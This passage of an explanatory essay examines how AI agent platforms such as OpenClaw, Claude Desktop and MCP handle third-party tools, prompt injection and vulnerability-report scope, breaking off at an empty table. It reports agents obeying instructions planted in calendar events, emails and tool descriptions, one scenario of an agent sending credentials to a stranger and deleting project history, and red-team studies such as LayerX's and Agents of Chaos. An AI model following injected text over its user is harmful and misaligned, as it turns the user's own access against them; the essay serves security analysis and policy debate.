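# How AI Agent Platforms Make Users Responsible for Third-Party Tools and Content

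## Agents, third-party tools and trust boundaries

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on its output, for example by running a command, opening a web page, sending an email or moving a file. The program that connects them is an agent platform. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw are all agent platforms, and they accept third-party tools, which are add-ons made by someone other than the platform's maker. A third-party tool might link the agent to a calendar, a company database or a payment service. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, because the work people give them involves web pages, emails and shared documents.

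A third-party tool may be malicious, and a web page may contain text that makes the agent act against its user. The platform's maker, the tool's author, the marketplace (a catalogue from which users install tools) or the user who installed the tool could in principle have prevented the harm. Security policies, on-screen prompts and contracts often assign the risk to the user in advance. Judging whether that is reasonable takes some knowledge of how agents work.

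### One request, step by step

Suppose someone connects Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to Google Calendar and later types "sort out my calendar". The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard started by Anthropic that gives agents access to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Google runs one for Calendar, and it counts as a third-party tool for Claude users because Google does not make Claude.

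The platform first requests a list of the server's tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), this list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools, including `list_events`, `suggest_time`, `update_event` and `delete_event`. The platform copies the server's list into the model's context, the running text the model works from, which also contains the platform maker's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new message.

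The model selects from the nine tools by itself, based on the context and the user's words. MCP's term for this is "model-controlled". No programmer wrote a rule connecting "sort out" with any of the tools. To use one, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and other software carries out the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The result is added to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a response that requests no tool.

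For the calendar, the model would probably start by requesting `list_events` for the coming week. The result contains titles, times, guests and descriptions, some of them written by whoever sent the invitations. If two meetings are at the same time, the model may request `update_event` to move one, read the result, and go on to the next conflict.

Each of these calls runs with the user's own access. Once the user has signed in and granted permission, Google's server inherits "the same permissions and data governance controls as the user". A request to delete a meeting therefore carries the user's authority, no matter what in the context led the model to make it. Before sensitive actions, such as changing a shared event, Google's server can send a prompt through the platform asking the user to approve that one action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is less strict. It recommends,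 but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a tool call, using "should" rather than "must".

### Code from strangers and text from strangers

Running other people's code is an old risk, and third-party tools carry it too. A local MCP server is a program that the user downloads and runs on their machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns that if the server is malicious, an attacker can execute any command with the privileges of the application that launched it. The *Research Briefing* from Wiz, a cloud security company, likens installing a local server to using a package manager, the tool programmers use to download each other's code. In both cases the user is running arbitrary code. A remote server runs on its supplier's computers and can't directly access the user's disk, but it receives whatever the agent sends and can use any account access the user has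 granted.

Skills are a newer kind of tool. Each is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the name and description of every installed skill are in the model's context from the start. The full instructions load only when the model selects the skill for a task. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the agent runs scripts and only their output enters the context. This keeps the context short, but the model usually hasn't read the code it runs, so it is unsafe to rely on the model to notice a hostile script.

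How much damage a script can do depends on where it runs. A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach, and the limit is enforced whatever the model or the script's author tries to do. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same skill file runs inside a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added isolation modes.

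The meaning of "plugin" has changed. According to Li and colleagues, the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 ran only on their suppliers' servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and went through a mandatory review before listing. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Today a plugin is more often a bundle, and Anthropic lets developers include a local MCP server in one. Someone who remembers the older plugins may expect the newer ones to be reviewed and confined too, but they don't necessarily have those protections.

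Agents also take in text from strangers, and they differ from most software in how they handle it. An email program only displays the sentence "delete all of Friday's meetings", but an agent that reads it in an event description may delete the meetings. The language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of the event as one stream, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should act on. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in a message, page, file or tool description to make an agent follow someone other than its user.

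Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers typed fragments of it into web forms and got the database to run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as data. In the post's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy"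 because an outsider who lacks its privileges can get it to use them on the outsider's behalf.

Developers can train models to prioritise users' instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter for known attacks. These measures make attacks harder but may never make them impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. This is unproven, but it is supported by a long record of published defences that failed once attackers adapted to them. A platform that gives its agent dangerous tools therefore has good reason to plan for some injections succeeding.

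Google similarly warns users of its own calendar server that events may contain hidden instructions that let an attacker change, steal or delete their data. It advises them to avoid having the agent process events from unverified sources, and to review every action it takes. This advice is difficult to follow when a user asks an agent to sort out a calendar. Invitations come from other people, and the user has usually not checked every event for hidden text, since reading the events is part of what they asked the agent to do.

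Tool descriptions can carry an attack even earlier, because they enter the context as soon as the platform connects to a server, before the agent has used any of its tools. *Jumping the line*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2025, showed that a malicious server could put instructions in a description and change how the model used other, legitimate tools, without the agent ever calling the malicious one. The applications and models the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the planted instruction. Models have changed a good deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about how often such an attack would work now. But the route still exists, because the July 2026 specification has servers supply descriptions before the model selects a tool. An approval prompt that appears when the agent calls a tool comes too late to stop the description from reaching the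 model.

Skills are harder to filter than calendar events. A filter can at least look for commands in a calendar event, which should contain none, but a skill consists of commands. As Li and colleagues observe, the skill format has no boundary between instructions and data, so a filter would have to tell a harmful instruction from a useful one by its content.

Anthropic tells users to treat a skill like software they are installing and to review every file in it. The comparison is fair for code, and also for the instructions in the package if the user can read them critically. But this review doesn't cover content that reaches the agent later, such as an invitation that arrives the following week.

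### What a trust boundary settles

A trust boundary separates the trusted parts of a system from the code, data and people that have to be checked. In the standard design, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out, a trusted component checks every request from the untrusted side against a policy, then allows or refuses it. The paper treats the language model as untrusted, along with most tools and everything they return, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

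The system treats everything on the trusted side of a boundary as safe without checking it again, which is sensible only if someone else has checked it. On an Android phone, Google's engineers, the app's developer and the user share this work. The engineers define the possible permissions, the developer picks the ones that the app's fairly fixed set of functions needs, and the user sees the choice. An agent has no fixed set of functions. "Sort out my calendar" could require reading a few events or deleting a dozen, and no developer listed the permissions for that request in advance.

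Even so small a request involves parts that quite different people control:

| Part | Who writes or runs it | Who can limit what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model's developer | Platform, by checking its requests before running them |
| Local MCP server or skill script | Tool's author writes it; it runs on the user's machine | Platform or user, with a sandbox |
| Remote MCP server | Tool's supplier, on its own machines | Account provider, within the access the user granted |
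| Tool descriptions and skill instructions | Tool's author | Whoever decides to install the tool |
| Invitations, emails, web pages | Anyone | Platform, by restricting the agent after it has read them |

Formally, the platform has the largest share of the checking. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol makes the host, the application the user runs, responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. According to the same page, servers "should be extremely easy to build", and hosts take on the complicated work. The July 2026 revision went further in this direction. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

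An MCP server can label its tools, for example as read-only, and a platform can use the label to skip an approval prompt. Because a hostile server can label its tools falsely, platforms must disregard labels unless they come from a trusted server. Each platform decides which servers to trust. In a March 2026 blog post, the MCP project reported that most client applications "still treat installation itself as the trust signal" and make no further distinctions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). On such a platform, installing a tool moves it inside the trust boundary, and everything afterwards depends on whatever checks the user made before installing it.

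A maker's threat model states which attackers and attacks the product is meant to withstand. A report about anything else is out of scope, so the maker will not treat it as a vulnerability in its product. Whether a report is in scope often depends on whether it shows a boundary bypass, an attack that defeats a check the product claims to enforce. If a platform promises to ask before its agent deletes a calendar event, and a malicious invitation gets an event deleted without the question appearing, that is a boundary bypass. If the user had turned the question off because it came up forty times a day, the same invitation could get the event deleted without defeating any check. The attacker would have misused access that the user had already granted, and the maker could say that the product worked as designed.

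The user loses the same meeting in both cases, but the second can be hard to notice from the inside. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sketches a scenario in which a developer's agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions, sends the developer's cloud credentials to a stranger and deletes the project's history. Because the agent has the developer's ordinary privileges, the log shows only legitimate-looking tool calls.

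Users can become responsible for losses like these in four ways. Rules on vulnerability reports can exclude harm done by tools the user installed or content the agent read. Prompts record the user's consent, sometimes to things few users could assess. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires applications with one-click installation to show the exact command they are about to run, but lists as a remaining risk that users may approve malicious commands anyway. Contract terms can assign the loss to the user after the fact. Finally, where a marketplace checks little, whoever installs a tool has to check it themselves. Li and colleagues found that the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review before publication.

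## Vulnerability policies that exclude third-party tools and content

When a researcher finds a way to attack a program, its makers have to decide whether the program is at fault. Many open-source projects explain how they decide in a file called SECURITY.md, kept with the code. The file lists where to send a report, what to include and which kinds of report the maintainers will close without a fix. If the maintainers accept a report, they usually repair the code in private and then publish an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem. Public databases copy the advisory, and scanning tools use those databases to warn people still running an affected version. None of this happens when the maintainers close a report as invalid, even if the attack works.

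OpenClaw is a useful case because its policy is long and explicit and has changed several times. It is an open-source agent platform that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its agents can run shell commands, read and write files, and send messages in the user's name.

### OpenClaw's rule

The Gateway is the central program in an OpenClaw installation. It receives messages and passes work to the agent. Plugins run inside the Gateway's process, so they are not isolated from the rest of the system. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* therefore places them in the "trusted computing base", the components that everything else has to rely on. An installed plugin gets "the same trust level as local code running on that gateway host". It can read the user's files and run commands with the same privileges as OpenClaw, and OpenClaw regards this as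 expected behaviour.

A report about a plugin therefore has to show a boundary bypass. The policy's examples include plugins that load without authentication, get around an allowlist, or escape the sandbox or file path checks. Reports of prompt injection are also out of scope unless the attack defeats a policy, an authentication check or the sandbox.

OpenClaw bases its injection rule on the assumption that the model is "**not** a trusted principal", and it tells users to assume that hostile text can steer the model. Protection therefore has to come from authentication, limits on tools, sandboxing and approval prompts for commands. On this view, fooling the model does not in itself bypass any protection that OpenClaw relies on.

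For the fastest handling, OpenClaw also asks reporters for the exact file, function and lines at fault, a working demonstration against a current version, and an explanation of why none of the exclusions applies. It gives low priority to reports that don't suggest a fix.

### From three exclusions to eighteen

The February 2026 policy was much shorter. In version 2026.2.12, OpenClaw listed only three exclusions: exposing the software to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "prompt injection attacks", with no conditions. By version 2026.2.19, OpenClaw had added a section describing plugins as trusted code to those three exclusions.

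By March, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* had eleven exclusions, and the one for prompt injection applied only to attacks that did not bypass a boundary. By June, it had eighteen. The additions included reports that an approval prompt does not account for everything a command might load, and reports that OpenClaw's warnings detect a disguised command on one route but miss it on another. In September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* still listed prompt injection without a boundary bypass among the findings "closed as no-action". The list now also included a default setting that lets agents on one Gateway read each other's conversations, including those of other users.

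The maker added exclusions over time, but it also narrowed the wording on prompt injection. Taken literally, the February wording excluded every report of prompt injection, including one in which the attacker broke out of the sandbox. The March wording allows that report. Most of the later exclusions apply the bypass test to a particular kind of report, presumably because the maintainers kept receiving reports of that kind.

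GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), dated 3 March, is formatted as an ordinary vulnerability notice, with a severity of 5.3 out of 10, a list of affected versions (all those before 2026.2.19) and an instruction to upgrade. But it describes a "trust-boundary clarification" about plugins running commands. It mentions no reduction in what a plugin can do, and the June policy still gives plugins the same privileges as OpenClaw itself, so the upgrade apparently clarified the risk to users without reducing it.

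### Three reports put through the rule

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on its standard settings and three researchers each send in a report.

If someone reported a calendar plugin that copies the user's private files to a stranger's server, OpenClaw would close the report because the user installed the plugin, and installing it grants access to read files. If the plugin came from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, the marketplace's operators might remove it, but OpenClaw would not change its code.

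Suppose another researcher emails the user a message with hidden instructions, and the agent reads it and runs a command that deletes a folder. OpenClaw would also close this report if the user had kept the default settings, because the email would not have bypassed any security check. According to the trust model page, commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts by default, and the June policy lists the sandbox as off by default. As with the deleted calendar event, OpenClaw should accept the report if the user had turned on approval prompts and none had appeared. If a prompt had appeared and the user had clicked "allow", OpenClaw would probably close the report, because the user authorised the command.

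The remaining researcher shows that a plugin can load without the user's approval. OpenClaw would accept this report, since the policy lists unauthenticated loading as an example of a bypass, and it has accepted similar reports of real flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026), an entry in the database of Croatia's computer emergency team, describes one with a severity of 8.8. While setting up a chat channel, OpenClaw looked for plugins in the workspace, the folder the agent works in, before it looked at the plugins it ships with, so a malicious plugin in the workspace could take the place of a genuine one. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41396* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which a settings file in the workspace could change the folder from which OpenClaw loaded its trusted plugins.

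The file-stealing plugin and the uninvited plugin could contain the same code and do the same damage. OpenClaw treats them differently because the user chose to install only the first. The rule therefore depends heavily on that choice, whether the user studied the plugin's code for an hour or clicked a button.

A problem can still count as a vulnerability when the user chose to proceed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) concerns the security scan that OpenClaw runs when someone installs a plugin. If the scan failed, the installation could continue, and an attacker could benefit when users carried on "despite visible scan warnings". The problem received a vulnerability number even though these users had ignored a warning, and it affects only versions before 2026.3.31. OpenClaw had promised this check and did not enforce it. If OpenClaw had never offered a scan, the same users could have installed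 the same plugin without anyone recording a flaw.

### The trust page and the threat model

OpenClaw has published two other documents about scope, and someone who read either one first might get a different idea of what the project covers.

OpenClaw's trust page says that its security program covers the whole ecosystem, including third-party plugins and the skills on ClawHub, and that "Nothing is out of scope." This may be compatible with the eighteen exclusions, since the program consists of threat modelling, code review and monitoring, and a project can study a danger without accepting every bug report about it. But the trust page also invites vulnerability reports and gives response times for them, including a target of seven days to fix a critical flaw, and SECURITY.md refers reporters to this page for full instructions. The trust page also says that some serious findings may qualify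 for bounties, while SECURITY.md says there is no budget for paid reports.

The documents also give different defaults. According to the trust page, OpenClaw denies commands that are not on an allowlist and asks the user for approval. The trust model page describes the opposite default as "intentional UX". In November 2026, *Security*, the entry page to OpenClaw's security documentation, still described the defaults as conservative, citing controls over who can message the agent and where the Gateway accepts connections. These differences matter because the bypass test depends on which checks exist. Someone who had read only the trust page would expect the malicious email to trigger an approval prompt, and would expect OpenClaw to treat a missing prompt as a flaw.

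OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* describes the dangers much more openly. It follows MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and rates the risk that remains after OpenClaw's existing defences. It rates this risk as critical for direct prompt injection, in which an attacker messages the agent, because the defence is "detection only, no blocking". The risk from instructions hidden in web pages or emails is high, because the model may ignore the markers that OpenClaw puts around outside text. Malicious skills are also rated high, because skills run with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox. The threat model gives the same rating to the manipulation of tool inputs, with the reason "relies on user judgment".

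OpenClaw's threat model refers readers to SECURITY.md for which vulnerability reports are in scope. A developer can consistently exclude reports of a danger it admits but doesn't know how to remove, and users are better off knowing about the danger. However, OpenClaw also lists the exclusion of these reports as a current mitigation against direct prompt injection, alongside pattern detection and the marking of outside text. This is strange because closing reports doesn't make an attack any harder. The entry may only be a cross-reference in the wrong row, but it overstates the number of defences.

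### The case for excluding them

If OpenClaw accepted the report about the file-stealing plugin, its maintainers would have to stop plugins from reading files or publish an advisory that no update could resolve. Many useful plugins need to read files, and a malicious author can turn any of them into a plugin that steals files. People have always been able to run harmful programs on their own computers, and few would call that a flaw in the operating system. OpenClaw points out in *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post about its security plans, that plugins can come from GitHub, a private registry or a file someone sends. It adds that the project "should not pretend users do not own their own machines".

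Prompt injection raises a similar difficulty. David C argues that it has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. If he is right, an advisory about it would accurately list every version as affected and none as fixed, which would not help anyone decide which version to run. A programmer can usually repair a boundary bypass, by contrast, within a week.

OpenClaw's maintainers also receive a large number of reports. GitHub recorded 1,309 security reports from 10 January to 30 April 2026, about twelve a day, according to *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post by the project's founder on OpenClaw's blog. The maintainers, most of whom have day jobs, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they closed 95. The founder also recalls that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January after a flood of reports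 that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable. The founder writes that OpenClaw needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox".

Reports would still need sorting if AI improved, because maintainers can run out of time for genuine flaws too. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find weaknesses in other people's software. Seven months after it began, developers had fixed only 217 of the thousands of flaws it had reported, by one researcher's count (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic now also sends AI-written reports that no human has reviewed to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

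The flaws that pass OpenClaw's test are serious enough to deserve the maintainers' time. Trail of Bits audited the project in 2026 and confirmed 24 of them, two with high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). They included permissions that were lost when a request passed through several steps, and cases in which OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. Only the maintainers can fix such flaws, and explaining that plugins execute code takes time away from that work.

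I̶ find the argument about plugins stronger than the one about numbers.

The 746 closed reports are not evidence that the rule is a good one, because the rule is part of the reason they were judged invalid. The founder's examples of worthless reports include "plugins execute code", which critics want OpenClaw to take seriously. The total does not separate reports like this from those that were wrong. The shortage of volunteers has also eased. The founder says that Tencent has added full-time maintainers, Nvidia has contributed engineering time, and OpenAI supports the project. A large company that sells an agent platform could not use a lack of resources to justify the same rule.

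### How a sorting rule comes to decide what gets fixed

The main objection is that a rule for sorting reports gradually becomes the definition of a security problem. An accepted report gets a severity, a public advisory and, under the trust page's targets, a target date for a fix. It can also lead to a new automated rule for checking code. OpenClaw checks new code against 148 of these rules, each based on an advisory, a report or a review finding, and considers every newly patched advisory for another. A report closed as "no-action" gets no deadline and is unlikely to lead to a rule. Researchers notice the difference too, because attacks that the policy excludes don't earn them a numbered OpenClaw vulnerability, which the founder calls "a career trophy".

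The bypass test also excludes weaknesses caused by a missing boundary, since a report must show that an existing one failed. The security consultancy NCC Group argues in *Securing Agentic AI* that an agent exposed to untrusted input should lose access to its most powerful tools, and that OpenClaw lacks the means to separate trusted from untrusted data in this way. If that is right, the missing separation may be the most important weakness in the product, yet no one could report it under the policy. Perversely, a maker that removes an approval prompt also rules out any report about bypassing it.

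The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, is about whether its tests reflected ordinary use. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found what OpenClaw's founder concedes were "ugly failures". The founder objects that they disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. Running agents with administrator rights and guardrails off is not a normal installation. But according to OpenClaw's own documentation, commands run without a sandbox or approval prompts by default, so part of the set-up was closer to ordinary use than the founder suggests.

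OpenClaw works on some problems that its policy excludes. It has built a shared library that stops plugins from accidentally writing outside their folders, and it is experimenting with approval prompts that take the user's task into account. The policy also says that some excluded reports can lead to "hardening". The maintainers choose which excluded problems to fix, and users receive no advisory about the ones that remain.

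An advisory from May 2026 shows that the rule can apply more broadly than its critics suppose. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, concerns a tool that lets an agent change OpenClaw's settings. A guard was supposed to block changes to sensitive settings, but it relied on a list that the maintainers updated by hand, and the list fell behind as OpenClaw grew. A model manipulated by prompt injection could then change how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials, and the changes would survive a restart. The maintainers switched to a list of permitted settings, so the agent can now change only a few harmless ones.

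OpenClaw kept the severity at high even though only the owner's agent could use the tool. It reasoned that the model is not a trusted principal and that the guard is the boundary between the model and the user. OpenClaw treated this prompt injection as a vulnerability because it had put a check between the model and the agent's security settings. It could in principle add similar checks for the user's files or the shell, but this is harder in practice because people install OpenClaw to use files and the shell, whereas they seldom need it to rewrite its own security settings. The guard may also protect less than it appears to, because an agent with unrestricted shell access on a default installation could probably edit the settings file directly.

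Later advisories have not changed the policy on plugins. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a July entry, describes a flaw that could send the Gateway's credentials to an address chosen by the model. It adds that installed plugins "remain trusted" unless an attack crosses a separate boundary.

### Policies further down the chain

Other developers build products on top of OpenClaw and write policies of their own. Two small projects, in OpenClaw Wrapper's *Security Policy* and ClawSuite's *Security Policy*, draw the line around their own code:

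| Policy | Third-party code out of scope | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Whatever an installed plugin does with the access it has | Out of scope without a boundary bypass |
| OpenClaw Wrapper | Flaws in OpenClaw itself | Out of scope |
| ClawSuite | Flaws in OpenClaw's Gateway and in other dependencies | Not mentioned |

Two projects that depend on OpenClaw show how such policies interact, though they are poor evidence about the industry as a whole. ClawSuite asks researchers to report Gateway flaws to OpenClaw and other flaws to whoever maintains the affected code. This is normal and usually sensible, since the people who wrote the code are best placed to fix it.

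It works less well for the email that deletes a folder. ClawSuite's developers can fairly refer the researcher to OpenClaw, because OpenClaw's agent read the email and ran the command. OpenClaw's maintainers can then close the report as prompt injection without a boundary bypass. Both projects would have followed their policies, but the next person to receive such an email would have the same settings and no advisory to warn them.

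## Safe tools that become dangerous together

Someone who reads a plugin's code before installing it could in principle notice that it steals files. Tools that are harmless on their own can do the same damage when combined, and reading each tool's code would not reveal the problem. Software can also inherit a risky default from a component its users have never heard of. Security companies reported a prominent case of each of these last two risks in 2026. These companies benefit when a problem looks large because they sell security products, so their figures deserve some scrutiny.

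### A calendar and a command line

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February, is about desktop extensions, which are add-ons for Anthropic's desktop app. Each extension is an MCP server packaged for one-click installation. It looks like a browser extension, but it runs without a sandbox and with the user's full privileges.

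LayerX's researchers gave Claude access to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the user's computer. They created a calendar event whose description contained plainly visible instructions to download some code and run it. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event and used Desktop Commander to follow the instructions. Neither tool malfunctioned, since the calendar tool returned the event and Desktop Commander ran the commands it received.

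LayerX said the problem affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rated it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for severity. It did not say how many of those users had a combination of tools that would make the attack possible, and the number is probably smaller.

Anthropic declined to fix the zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson said the attack only works on someone who has installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts".

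LayerX had written that the attack needed "no confirmation prompt". Both statements can be true if the user had earlier told Claude to stop asking before using these tools. LayerX doesn't mention any such setting. This is a serious omission, because a user with approval prompts still on could have refused the command.

Geordie, another security firm, thought the score was too high. Its *Technical Advisory* (2026) gave the problem 7.7 on CVSS, which is still high, and arrived at "medium" after adding a lower score for risks specific to agents. Geordie treated the need for a particular pair of tools as a condition of the attack, and the request to Claude as participation by the user. Both choices seem right, since the calendar event does nothing on a computer where Claude can't run commands. Geordie also argued that the attack was already well known, but this is a weaker reason for a lower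 score, because a familiar attack does as much damage as a new one.

According to Geordie's advisory, people who set up MCP servers by hand face the same risk. Claude's built-in connectors can also supply the hostile text, so adding one extension might be enough to expose a user.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed | What others asked of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol author (the MCP project) | Models choose tools by themselves | Require user confirmation instead of recommending it | Nothing separate; LayerX went to Anthropic about its app |
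| Platform (Anthropic) | Its app had access to the list of installed tools and the text Claude had read | Sandbox extensions, or ask before a command that follows outside text | LayerX wanted consent before calendar data reached a command tool; Anthropic declined |
| Tool authors | What their own tool does, but not what else the user has installed | Desktop Commander could restrict its commands, at the cost of usefulness | Nothing |
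| User | Which tools they had installed, but perhaps not that an event could trigger a command | Remove a tool or keep approval prompts on | Anthropic asked for the caution people use with other third-party software |

### The flaws Anthropic did accept

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had responded very differently to a report from Koi, another security company. Koi had found flaws in Anthropic's own extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The three extensions had been downloaded more than 350,000 times in total. Each one inserted text from Claude into a command without checking it. The Chrome extension, for example, was only supposed to open a web address, but a specially written address could make it run other commands. An attacker could put that address on a web page and wait for Claude to read the page while answering an ordinary question.

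Anthropic rated the flaws high severity, with a score of 8.9. Koi reported them on 3 July 2025, Anthropic released the full fix on 28 August, and Koi confirmed in September that it worked.

In both Koi's attack and LayerX's, text written by a stranger leads to a stranger's code running on the user's computer. But the Chrome extension in Koi's attack did something it was never meant to do, and a programmer could fix it by making it treat the address as plain text. Desktop Commander, the tool in LayerX's attack, is meant to run commands, so it had no equivalent mistake. OpenClaw makes much the same distinction in its test for a boundary bypass.

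Authorship may have mattered too. Anthropic had written the extensions that Koi tested and could not refer the report to anyone else.

### What two approvals cover

Anthropic's reply to LayerX, which depends on the user having approved both tools, is partly convincing. Desktop Commander is open about what it does, and people install it because it does so much. In *Claude Cowork Might Be the Most Consequential Piece of Software*, the newsletter writer promptedbyeric calls it the most important extension because it lets Claude "actually do things on your machine". Someone who installs it for that reason has accepted that Claude may run commands, sometimes the wrong ones. Claude also reads outside text in much of its work, so the calendar only adds one more route for an attack.

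The user agrees to let Claude read events when they connect the calendar, and to let it run commands for them when they install Desktop Commander. Together, the tools may allow anyone who can send the user an invitation to run commands on the user's computer. The user can foresee this risk only if they know about prompt injection, and neither approval requires them to.

A company that lets an assistant open letters from strangers and pay bills has not agreed to pay everyone who writes in. It relies on the assistant to judge which requests to pay, and a user could easily assume that Claude will do the same.

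The order of approvals matters as well. Suppose someone installs Desktop Commander in January, when Claude reads only files they wrote themselves, and connects their calendar in March. Connecting the calendar changes what the earlier approval permits, but the user has no particular reason to revisit that approval unless the platform asks again.

The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and the 50 extensions in LayerX's count make 1,225. Most pairs are harmless. A user can avoid checking them all by following Geordie's advice not to install tools that read outside data alongside tools that execute code, but an agent loses much of its appeal if it can't read email, calendars or the web while it has access to a command line.

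So a developer who understands prompt injection and has turned off the approval prompts does accept the combination of A and B by approving each one. But a one-click installer is bound to attract people who have never heard of prompt injection, and the same claim doesn't hold for them.

The platform can more easily notice the problem because it handles both the calendar event and the command. LayerX says there is no legitimate reason to pass calendar data to a command tool without the user's consent at least once. This is a slight overstatement, since someone might put "run the backup script" in their own calendar, and programmers often ask agents to follow installation instructions from a web page. The platform could still allow these uses if it asked the user for permission before running the command instead of blocking it.

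In December 2026, Anthropic still ran desktop extensions with the user's own permissions. It let users block individual tools, and it advised people adding a server by its web address to click "Always allow" only for servers they trust. That advice would not have helped against LayerX's attack, because the danger came from the event and both servers were trustworthy. Administrators can also set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked", according to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*. Setting Desktop Commander to "ask" would restore the missing prompt, but users would see it for every command, including those unrelated to outside text.

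Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs shell commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. But MCP servers bundled with plugins still run directly on the user's device, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. A company can disable those servers and desktop extensions. Claude's resistance to hostile text may also have improved since February, so the same event might fail today.

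### A default inherited from the official kits

The dispute over OX Security's report is about how the official MCP software kits start local servers, a design decision that most users never see. Developers usually add MCP to a product with one of these kits, which handle the connection to each server. For a local server, the connection usually runs over stdio (standard input and output), the basic channels through which programs exchange text. The kit starts the program named in the product's settings, then checks whether it behaves like an MCP server. If it doesn't, the kit returns an error, but the program has already run.

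Settings that specify which program a computer runs are harmless if the computer's owner wrote them, because the owner could have run the program anyway. They become dangerous when a product lets someone else write them. The clearest example in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* is LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM. OX found 915 copies on the public internet. Anyone who could reach a copy could add an "MCP server" without logging in, which let them choose a program for the machine hosting it to run.

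OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, gives much larger figures. Besides the figures in its title, it reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and more than 200 open-source projects. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

The download figure is the least informative. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX and promotes its author's own security tool, breaks it down into 73 million downloads of the official Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. Software built on the kit often downloads it as well, so the total probably counts some installations twice. More importantly, a product that uses the kit is exposed in this way only if an outsider can influence its settings. The six platforms are better evidence because OX showed that the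 attack worked on them.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVEs (public identifiers for vulnerabilities) for twelve products built on MCP, including LiteLLM, Flowise and Windsurf. None of the CVEs is for the official kits. Of the ten CVEs in the April announcement, OX marked three as patched, one as answered with a warning and six as only reported.

### Who should have checked the settings

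OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January. It wanted the kits to run only commands that developers had approved in advance, or at least to make developers switch on a setting marked as dangerous before running anything else. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that "this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic considers developers who build on the kits responsible for checking what goes into them. MCP had belonged to a Linux Foundation body since December 2025, but Anthropic still maintained the reference kits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

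| | What they knew | What they could have changed | What others asked of them |
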